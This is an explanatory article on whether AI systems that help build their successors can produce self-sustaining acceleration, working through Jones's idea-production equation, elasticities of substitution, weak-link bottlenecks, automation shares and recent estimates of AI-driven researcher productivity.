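# Input bottlenecks in recursive AI improvement, and whether economic growth relieves them

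## How AI that improves AI depends on researchers, compute and data

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. Economists and AI researchers study this as a feedback loop in which better systems speed up research, and faster research produces better systems sooner. It is unclear whether the loop will accelerate on its own, because AI research also needs inputs that better software doesn't necessarily supply, mainly skilled people's time, computation ("compute") and data. An input is a bottleneck when it grows so slowly that adding more of the others helps less and less. A second feedback loop may relieve the shortage, because more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute and data.

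### How developers build a model

Developers train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, in two stages. In pre-training, a learning procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts a very large body of text well. In post-training, developers train the model further on worked examples and practice tasks so that it follows instructions and solves problems.

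Before the training run that produces a released model, AI companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test which ideas work and train models that they never release, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Their research group, Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models.

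People direct this search, with growing help from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. It also matches or outperforms skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but is still far behind them at choosing which goals to pursue.

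Five inputs enter the process, and each has a symbol.

| Symbol | Input | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| L | Human research labour | Finds better methods |
| E | Experimental compute | Tests ideas, apart from the final training run |
| K | Inference compute | Runs trained models, here as AI researchers |
| T | Training compute | Carries out the run that produces a model |
| D | Data | Gives the model material to learn from |

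The first three inputs make up research effort, R, which produces better algorithms. Algorithms, training compute and data then produce a more capable model. A shortage of researchers therefore affects a different step from a shortage of training data.

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, A has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Between 2019, when it was released, and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 a year. Prediction accuracy is a narrow measure because it leaves out what a model can do with its predictions. Also, algorithms that save a lot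 of compute on large models may save less on small ones.

AI capabilities, C, are what a trained model can do. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many tests on a single scale. Another is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A company can raise C by improving its algorithms or by using more training compute with the algorithms it has.

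### Elasticity

An elasticity measures the strength of each link between these quantities. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If a restaurant hires 10 per cent more cooks, buys no more stoves and serves about 6 per cent more meals, the elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is about 0.6. If the elasticity stays at 0.6 however many cooks there are, doubling the cooks multiplies the number of meals by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

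Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1 per cent more cooks leads to 0.6 per cent more meals, and 1 per cent more meals raises drink sales by 0.5 per cent, then 1 per cent more cooks raises drink sales by 0.3 per cent (0.6 × 0.5).

### From Good's argument to an equation for ideas

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines, and so could design machines that surpass it. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) states that the process repeats, with each system building its successor, a step Good left implicit.

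Repeated improvement does not by itself produce an explosion. If each generation's improvement were half the size of the previous one, improvement would never stop, but the total gain would stay below twice the first improvement. Good's argument does not account for the size of each improvement or the effort it takes. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection, that the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or an input runs short.

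Economists already had an equation with both terms in it. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research workforce should bring faster growth, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the record of industrialised countries contradicted them. He proposed a modified model. In the notation of his later review, with a constant δ for the general productivity of research, its central equation is:

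growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Jones uses A for the stock of ideas in an economy. When the model is applied to AI, A is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is below one, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because some of them work on the same idea. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth as A rises.

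Evidence that β is above zero comes from many industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) converts this into a β of about 0.2. If there is no duplication (λ = 1), each doubling of density needs about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before. Jones's estimates of β are higher for the United States economy as a whole, at about 3, and for corn and soybeans, at 6 or 7. A β of 3 means that each doubling of productivity needs eight times the research effort of the one before.

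### The core feedback loop

Good's machine contributes to the research effort term in the equation. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, people and AI both improve algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The size of this loop can be measured by raising A by 1 per cent and calculating the change in Ȧ ("A-dot"), the yearly improvement in A. Below, ε(Y,X) is the elasticity of Y with respect to X.

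One effect is direct. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, so Ȧ changes by ε(Ȧ,A) per cent. This is the self-feedback elasticity, and in Jones's equation it equals 1 − β. The other effect runs through AI. With training compute unchanged, better algorithms raise capabilities by ε(C,A) per cent, and each per cent of extra capability raises Ȧ by ε(Ȧ,C) per cent. Multiplying along this chain gives the strength of the core feedback loop, and adding the direct effect gives the total elasticity. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds one:

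ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The threshold is one because a growth rate is a ratio, Ȧ divided by A. When A rises by 1 per cent, Ȧ has to rise by more than 1 per cent for growth to speed up. Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2 to the power (total elasticity − 1). The table shows the results for three values of total elasticity, assuming the first doubling takes one year.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate multiplied by | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
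|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 1.32 years | 1.74 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 0.87 years | 0.76 years | 0.29 years |

Since the self-feedback elasticity is 1 − β, the condition holds when the core loop is stronger than β. With a β of 0.8, a core loop of 0.4 gives the first row of the table and a core loop of 1.0 gives the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same boundary as the point where a gain in AI's research ability adds enough future productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. That point doesn't correspond to a particular level of intelligence, so even a brilliant system can be below it if ideas in its field run out quickly.

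In the simplest version of the loop, AI researchers are as good as human ones and do all the work. Better algorithms let each chip run more of them, so research effort is K × A. Jones's equation then gives a total elasticity of 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ exceeds β. Ord attributes this way of modelling AI research to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). He calls the result a "labour explosion" because the AI workers become more numerous but no cleverer. A labour explosion also requires better algorithms to reduce the compute needed to run a model as much as the compute needed to train it.

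Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to counting researchers in this way. If only the total mattered, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore treats the range of tasks AI can do at all as separate from the amount of work a chip delivers.

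### Feedback, automation, acceleration and explosion

Writers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for several different claims. METR (2026) lists some who apply it whenever a model's capabilities help produce better models, others who require growth faster than exponential, and others who require full autonomy. Anthropic, in the last group, uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it as a technical term and define the separate ideas instead.

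A feedback loop exists when a system's output becomes one of its later inputs. Most technologies have one, and AI has had one for a long time. AI research is fully automated only when AI does all the work. This differs slightly from automatability, the point at which AI could match human researchers' improvements on its own at equal cost, because regulation or slow adoption may keep people in the job after that point.

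Acceleration is self-sustaining if growth keeps speeding up even though no input from outside the loop grows. Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. A laboratory with no human researchers would still slow down if its total elasticity were 0.6. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that AI can do approaches 100 per cent without ever reaching it, yet progress can accelerate indefinitely with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. This requires the human-only share to shrink fast enough and the research work obtained from each chip to grow fast enough, and a surplus in one does not make up for a shortfall in the other.

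Strictly, an explosion means that capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. The last row of the table would lead to an explosion, because doubling times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, in this case about 7.7 years. Ord points out that this depends on treating the loop as continuous. Each round of a real loop takes some time, called the generation time, which may be months or years if it includes training a new model. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then outpace every exponential curve without becoming infinite, and Ord considers this the normal case for accelerating AI. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so the dispute is about acceleration and how far it would go.

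### The return to research

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but the condition needs only their ratio. In Jones's equation A grows at a steady rate when the extra research effort just offsets the extra difficulty, that is, when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, this gives the return to research:

return to research = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ ÷ β

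For computer chips, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the return is 5: each doubling of research effort bought about five doublings of density. Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio to rewrite their condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

In this feedback loop, doubling research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms raise capabilities, and higher capabilities add to research effort. If the resulting research effort has more than doubled, the next round is larger than the last. This form is useful because the first term, the effect of research effort on algorithms, can be estimated from past growth rates. That estimate assumes that A was growing steadily over the period measured and that research effort from AI affects algorithms as human effort did.

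Each of these elasticities is a slope at a single point, so the condition can stop holding when they change. They can rise. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They can also fall, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Extra capability also adds less to research when people or chips run short, and how much less depends on how easily one input can replace another. If the total elasticity stayed at 1.2 for five doublings of A, the growth rate would double. If the elasticity then dropped to 0.6, another two and a half doublings would return the growth rate to its starting value, with A about 180 times higher than at the start.

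## When a scarce input stops the loop

A person with 100 left shoes and 100 right shoes has 100 pairs. More left shoes add no pairs without more right shoes, so right shoes are the bottleneck and the elasticity of pairs with respect to left shoes is zero. Two brands of petrol are the opposite case, because a driver who runs short of one can use the other.

Research inputs can only partly replace one another. Suppose AI labour multiplies while the number of human researchers stays the same. If AI is a poor substitute for people, each extra per cent of AI labour adds less to research effort than the last, so the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour falls towards zero. This lowers ε(R,C), one of the three terms whose product must exceed one for acceleration to sustain itself. A severe enough bottleneck therefore ends the acceleration, however high the return to research is.

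Diminishing returns create a bottleneck only when the elasticity itself keeps falling. In the restaurant with a constant elasticity of 0.6, each extra cook adds fewer meals than the one before, but a thousand times as many cooks would still serve about 63 times as many meals, and the number of meals has no upper limit.

A bottleneck comes from the mix of inputs and goes away once the scarce one catches up. Harder ideas (β) are a separate problem, because they slow research even if people, chips and AI labour all grow in step. A physical ceiling, such as the limit on speeding up code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, stays fixed even if every input grows. In the economic feedback loop, revenue can pay for more of a scarce input such as chips and for the extra effort that harder ideas require, but it cannot raise a physical ceiling.

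### How far one abundant input can go

Economists describe the range between shoes and petrol with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two inputs it is:

Y = [s × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, here research effort. X is the scarce input and Z the abundant one. Each is measured as a multiple of its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight s, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the scarce input. If buyers get the most output they can for their money, s equals that input's present share of total cost.

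The remaining symbol, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution. When the price of one input rises by 1 per cent relative to the other, buyers use σ per cent less of it relative to the other. σ is zero for shoes and infinite for petrol. A σ of exactly one gives constant elasticities, as in the restaurant.

Now hold the scarce input at 1 and let the abundant one grow without limit. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. At a σ of 0.5, for example, it is −1, so the second term in the brackets is (1 − s) ÷ Z, which shrinks to nothing as Z grows. Only s remains inside the brackets, and output approaches a ceiling:

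maximum Y = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

If σ is one or more, output has no ceiling. The table shows output, as a multiple of its present level, when the two inputs start with equal weight (s = 0.5).

| σ | Abundant input × 10 | Abundant input × 1,000 | Abundant input unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

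Much of the debate about AI research depends on small differences in σ. Infinitely many AI researchers would only double research effort if σ is 0.5, but would multiply it by 512 if σ is 0.9, which leaves room for a very long acceleration. The table also shows why the debate is hard to settle with data. After a ten-fold rise in the abundant input, the results for a σ of 0.7 and a σ of 0.9 are only about a fifth apart, which is easy to miss in noisy data, even though their ceilings differ by a factor of 100. The function also assumes that σ stays the same at every mix of inputs, so any forecast for a thousand-fold rise extrapolates from much smaller ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate σ between researchers and experimental compute in AI research, and they describe it as inconclusive.

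If research effort reaches a ceiling, algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly. Suppose σ is 0.5, so that research effort at most doubles, and λ = 1 and β = 0.8 in Jones's equation. Doubling effort at first doubles the growth rate of A. By the time A has risen 2.4-fold, ideas have become so much harder to find that the growth rate is back to its original level, and it keeps falling from there.

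### The case for weak links

Many economists expect σ to be well below one across the whole economy, and call the scarce tasks in such an economy "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to this view.

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services grow. Aghion, Jones and Jones start from this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

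In their model, the economy's output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below one. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. The share of income that goes to the automated tasks rises when machines take over more tasks. It falls as machines multiply, because their output gets cheaper and buyers don't purchase enough more of it to offset the lower price.

Aghion and colleagues call this a race and say that economists do not know enough about automation to predict the winner. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth is then steady, and people still earn about two-thirds of all income while doing a shrinking share of the tasks. The same forces can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the search for ideas.

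Charles Jones, who proposed the equation for ideas, gives a plainer example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones considers it distinctly possible that AI will speed up economic growth, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

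Jones and Tonetti (2026) measure this effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between tasks. They base this value partly on research into how easily machines replace workers. One survey puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as an upper limit for σ between tasks because, when wages rise, firms can also move a whole task from people to machines, which raises the measured elasticity between capital and labour above the elasticity between tasks.

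Their other reason is that the share of American business income paid for the use of computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, while computing power grew enormously. If σ were above one, the share should have risen. The fall is stronger evidence because computers also took on new tasks in those years, which on its own would have pushed the share up.

These numbers give small gains in the ceiling formula. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If AI could do an unlimited amount of everything that software now does, total output would rise by less than 1 per cent at a σ of 0.3 and by 2 per cent at a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does an unlimited amount of cognitive work, which is half of all paid work. That work accounts for a third of the economy, and output rises by less than a fifth. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth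 effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published version of Jones's essay counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs and gives a gain of 19 per cent, which matches the formula at a σ of about 0.2.

Both calculations depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would make the economy 3.4 times as large. Both also hold everything else fixed, so people whose work AI takes over add nothing elsewhere. If those people moved to tasks that still needed them, that work would be less scarce and output would rise further. This movement matters in a research laboratory, where an engineer who no longer writes code can spend the time choosing experiments.

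The historical part of the paper concerns total factor productivity, the growth in output that more workers and machines do not explain. Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. They find that American business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023, or 57 per cent with a σ of 0.1. Better machines at the old tasks would soon have stopped helping, because the tasks left to people would have limited output.

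That estimate rests on fragile data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each period. From its answers, the automated share was 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation went half as fast, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people each year drops from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1. They call their numbers preliminary. Their historical result also supports the other side of the argument, because they attribute most past growth to machines moving into new tasks, and AI could speed that up.

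Jones and Tonetti build this possibility into a simulation. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. If machines improve at the rate of American business as a whole since 1950, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) criticises the model and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

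So in this model, weak links delay an explosion but don't rule it out. The disagreement is largely about how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Estimates for the whole economy are weak evidence of how fast that happens in AI research, where most of the work is already done on computers.

### The race between AI labour and automation

The ceiling formula assumes that the tasks AI can do stay the same while AI labour grows. Davidson and colleagues drop that assumption in their reply. AI takes over more tasks as it becomes more capable, and if it does so fast enough, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth.

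Their argument uses the automation share, f, which is the fraction of research tasks that AI does. People do the rest, and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. (Davidson and colleagues write θ for it.) Let x be the ratio of AI labour to human labour. If both kinds of labour are spread evenly over their own tasks, the CES function gives the elasticity of effective labour, the combined work of people and AI, with respect to AI labour:

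elasticity = q ÷ (1 + q), where q = [f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ x^(1−σ)]^(1/σ)

Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the tasks (f = 0.9), σ is 0.5, and there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour. Each AI task then receives about 11 units of labour and each human task receives 10, so neither is scarce. The formula gives q = (9 ÷ √10)² = 8.1. The elasticity is 8.1 ÷ 9.1, or about 0.89, so one per cent more AI labour adds almost one per cent to effective labour.

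If AI labour grows a hundred-fold, to 1,000 times human labour, while f stays at 0.9, each AI task receives about 1,100 units and each human task still receives 10. The elasticity falls to about 0.08, so more AI labour adds almost nothing. Effective labour has risen from 11 to 93 times the human workforce, and further AI labour could not raise it past 100 times.

The result changes if AI also learns new tasks. If f rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while AI labour grows a hundred-fold, the elasticity ends at about 0.91, slightly higher than at the start. People concentrate on the remaining 1 per cent of tasks, each of which now receives ten times as much of their time. Effective labour reaches about 930 times the human workforce.

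Davidson and colleagues show that, in general, the share of tasks that people still do, 1 − f, has to shrink at least (1 − σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI to human labour grows. This follows from the formula for q. When f is close to one, f ÷ (1 − f) is nearly 1 ÷ (1 − f), which has to grow at least as fast as x^(1−σ) to keep q from falling. With a σ of 0.5, a hundred-fold rise in the ratio requires a ten-fold fall in the human share, as in the example. With a σ of 0.3, the human share has to fall 25-fold, and with a σ of 0.9, by only about a third.

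In a year when the ratio doubles, AI would have to take over 29 per cent of the remaining tasks at a σ of 0.5, and 38 per cent at a σ of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at only 1.7 per cent a year across American business and 4 per cent in the computer industry. But machines in those decades improved by just a few per cent a year relative to people, so slow automation was enough to keep up. The share of business income going to capital even rose, from 35 per cent in 1950 to 42 per cent in 2023. This record gives little evidence about whether automation could keep up if machines improved much faster.

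If the scarce input keeps pace, the elasticity of effective labour does not collapse, but the loop can still stall. It may be too weak to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, or other inputs, such as experimental compute, may run short in the meantime.

Davidson and colleagues' reply also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. There need not be a date when AI takes over the last task, because the human share can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, as in Tadepalli's model. If the share levels off above zero, the ratio keeps growing, the elasticity falls towards zero, and effective labour hits a ceiling.

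Progress may accelerate for a long time before that ceiling matters. If people always had to do 1 per cent of research tasks and σ were 0.5, effective labour could still reach 10,000 times the human workforce. With a σ of 0.1, it could reach only about 170 times. A permanently human task rules out endless acceleration, but how much acceleration comes first depends on σ and on how many such tasks there are.

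Past growth cannot show whether such tasks exist. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy in which people do 3 per cent of tasks for ever looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which machines eventually do everything. After that, growth explodes in the economy that becomes fully automated, while in the other it falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people might keep for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring an old building, neither of which is part of AI research. In AI research, the tasks that machines might not take over are matters of judgement, such as deciding which ideas are worth testing.

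### Growth spurts

Even if AI does all the research work on one part of a system, another part can hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. In their example, training a model requires two algorithms, and AI helps to improve only one of them. The compute costs of the two add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the algorithm that AI does not improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the algorithm that AI improves. This is a CES function with σ = 0.5, so the ceiling formula also applies.

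Suppose training takes 100 units of compute, 10 for the first algorithm and 90 for the second. If AI makes the second algorithm ten times as efficient, the total falls to 19 units, and overall efficiency rises about five-fold. Another ten-fold improvement brings the total to 10.9 units. However efficient the second algorithm becomes, training still takes at least 10 units, so overall efficiency can rise at most ten-fold.

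The acceleration ends much earlier than that. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second algorithm equals that algorithm's share of the cost, which starts at 0.9 and falls with every improvement. The falling share slows progress in two ways. Each improvement adds less to AI capabilities, and so less to further research, and it also raises overall efficiency by less.

Suppose the second algorithm's self-feedback elasticity is 0.2, and each per cent of overall efficiency adds 1.2 per cent to its yearly improvement through more capable AI. At the start, the total elasticity in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration in overall efficiency is 0.2 + (1.2 × 0.9) − 0.1, or 1.18, where the 0.1 is the penalty for the algorithm's shrinking cost share. This is above the threshold of one. Once the second algorithm is twice as efficient, training costs 55 units, the algorithm's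 share of the cost has fallen to 82 per cent, and the total elasticity is exactly one. Overall progress slows from there, although training still costs more than five times its minimum.

A company that saw only the first part of this process could mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion. The acceleration restarts only if AI also begins improving the first algorithm, so progress could come in spurts if AI moves from one part of the work to the next. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in making trained models run faster, and less with new architectures (the basic designs of models), which take far more to check.

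## Researcher time

When AI writes most of a laboratory's code, people still choose the problems, judge the results, track down faults and review the AI's code. If AI can't take over this work, human researchers become the bottleneck.

### What people still supply

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry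 over cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also tested judgement within a project. It picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and showed its models only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the tested model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, won 64 per cent. This comparison favours the models, because the researcher had gone wrong in every case. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

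The evidence on debugging is mixed. Claude once took two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, work that would normally take a person two to three days. Cunningham and colleagues, however, point to low pass rates on complex debugging problems in the system cards of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model.)

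Code review has become harder to keep up with because there is much more code to read, and Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck. AI can do part of this work too. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

How much this limits research depends on how much progress comes from choosing problems well. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, people who only set directions could each steer far more work than before. That would speed up research for a time, by an amount that depends on how much of the work AI can take over.

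### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models this dependence for research in general. (He is not the Charles Jones of the equation for ideas.) In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include both AI and ordinary instruments. The CES function combines their work on many tasks into a rate of progress. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how easily one task can replace another.

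For the last of these, Jones relies on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found an elasticity of substitution, σ, below one in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. Their data came from differences between people, so the study is only indirect evidence about people and AI.

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by a factor of 2.25. A factor of 1.5 comes from the ceiling formula. The rest comes from hiring, because machine work now costs almost nothing and the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people, employing 1.5 times as many.

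The gains are much larger if these machines also take over tasks from people.

| Share of present human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25 per cent | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 9 |
| 90 per cent | 225 |

AI therefore can't speed up research ten-fold until it does more than half of what researchers now do. At 60 per cent, machines must become roughly 100 times as productive to achieve that speed-up, and at 80 per cent only about ten times. Automation alone isn't enough either, because if machines now do half of all tasks and take over the rest without getting any better on average, research speeds up by a factor of only 2.25.

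These are initial speed-ups, before ideas become harder to find. The spending shares also come from research as a whole, including fields that need telescopes and clinical trials. Jones expects far larger gains in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

### How much more one researcher gets done

Several groups have tried to measure how much AI already adds to the output of technical staff, but they don't all measure the same thing. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build a data display that would have taken a week by hand. That is a large gain in speed, but if the display hardly matters to the project, the gain in valuable work is small.

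METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave median multipliers of 1.4 to 2. On one of these questions, respondents put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

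Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and more than a third of the sample were academics or doctoral students. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Self-reports of this kind have been badly wrong before. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then. METR ran another such experiment in late 2025, but developers' reluctance to work without AI has made the gain hard to measure this way.

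Anthropic's staff report a larger gain. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the median answer in February for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was twice as much.

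Measuring productivity by counting code avoids relying on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. Not all of his colleagues accept his assumptions. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, AI helps them with nothing else, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other work is one, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

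Other values of σ hardly change this result. With a σ of 0.5, researchers move much of their time from coding to other work, so AI would have had to make coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The time they save raises their output 2.75-fold. With a σ of 2, they spend more time coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough, and their output rises 2.9-fold.

Kwa also uses the figure to argue against a very low σ. If σ were 0.3, coding would have to be 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5 per cent of their time on it. If he is right, the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy is too low for this part of AI research. The argument is weaker if AI writes longer code for the same job. METR's early-2025 experiment suggests that developers using AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines, with a wide margin of error. Adjusted for that extra length,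 code output would have risen only 4.4-fold, and a σ of 0.3 would require coding to be about 20 times as fast, which is easier to believe.

Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 after allowing for longer code and for AI helping less with the most important code. His central estimate is 2.5. The true gain would be smaller if people are writing a lot of code just because it has become easy or fun, and larger if AI also helps with work other than coding.

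Outside estimates are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a best guess of 1.55, which he calls low-confidence. His earlier *My picture of the present in AI* put the gain in engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. Todd cites Greenblatt for a figure of 1.6 and says the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, has a similar estimate. These estimates are informed judgements that partly draw on one another, so their agreement adds little evidence.

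### From one person's output to the pace of research

Even a reliable figure for the gain in one researcher's output would overstate the gain in the pace of AI progress. Researchers who work twice as fast still have the same chips for experiments. AI also improves through larger training runs, and working faster does not make those runs larger.

Greenblatt separates the two effects. He defines the gain in labour by asking how much faster all of a company's employees would have to work, without AI, for the company to do as well as it does now. He then estimates:

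gain in research progress = (gain in labour)^0.55 × (gain in experimental compute)^0.45

He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs. If compute keeps growing as before, a four-fold gain in labour therefore speeds up research about 2.15-fold and overall AI progress about 1.75-fold. The table applies his formula to each estimate, assuming that each measures a gain in labour as he defines it.

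| Estimate | Gain in one person's output | Implied gain in the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 1.8 |

The exponents are guesses too. Greenblatt considers 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour, which would put the last figure between 1.3 and 2.1.

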